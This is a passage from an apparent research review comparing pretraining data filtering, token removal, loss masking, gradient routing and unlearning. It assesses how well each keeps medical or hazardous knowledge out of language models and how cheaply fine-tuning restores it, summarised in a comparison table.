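RMU was used here in addition to filtering, so the table doesn't compare unlearning with filtering. It does suggest that an unlearning objective has a more lasting effect when applied during training than afterwards. Gradient ascent also caused no collapse, and the loss on general text was only 0.01 above the unfiltered model's. Ordinary pretraining continued between the ascent steps, which may have repaired the damage each time.

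The twentyfold gain is less impressive on medical questions, where a model trained with token removal alone had a similar loss on the correct answers by the end of the longest fine-tuning run. And 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the model had trained on. At the smallest model size, gradient ascent was much less effective without filtering. A larger model might learn medicine from ordinary training faster than occasional ascent steps could suppress it. Nobody has tried combining gradient ascent with loss masking, but it might work better than ascent with an untreated corpus, because masking at least removes the direct reward for predicting medical words.

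### The methods against the three claims

Only Rathi and Radford have compared loss masking, token removal, document filtering and RMU on the same subject. In their largest models, RMU was the easiest to reverse and token removal was the hardest. The table combines their results with those of the other experiments, which differ in model size and subject. "Untested" means none of these experiments measured it.

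| Method | Not produced | Not possessed | Not cheaply regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss masking | Largely achieved for names, email signatures and medical text; only partly for copying | Near chance on medical exams, but better than untreated models at recognising toxic text. Use of dangerous documents in the prompt: untested | Somewhat better than document filtering for medicine. Copying and names: untested |
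| Token removal | Achieved for medical text | Near chance on medical exams. Use of documents in the prompt: untested | Better than document filtering, by a factor of between 1.3 and 9 |
| Document filtering | Achieved, though less strongly than with token removal | Near chance on fill-in questions about biological threats, but the model can use documents in the prompt | Lasted through 300 million tokens in the largest models; much less on medical text in smaller ones |
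| Gradient routing | Achieved for Spanish and biology in small models | Untested in the SGTM experiments, which measured only loss | For SGTM, about as good as document filtering |
| Unlearning | Achieved | Not achieved by standard methods for facts from pretraining; newer methods do better | Not achieved by standard methods; distillation afterwards helps, most clearly in small models |
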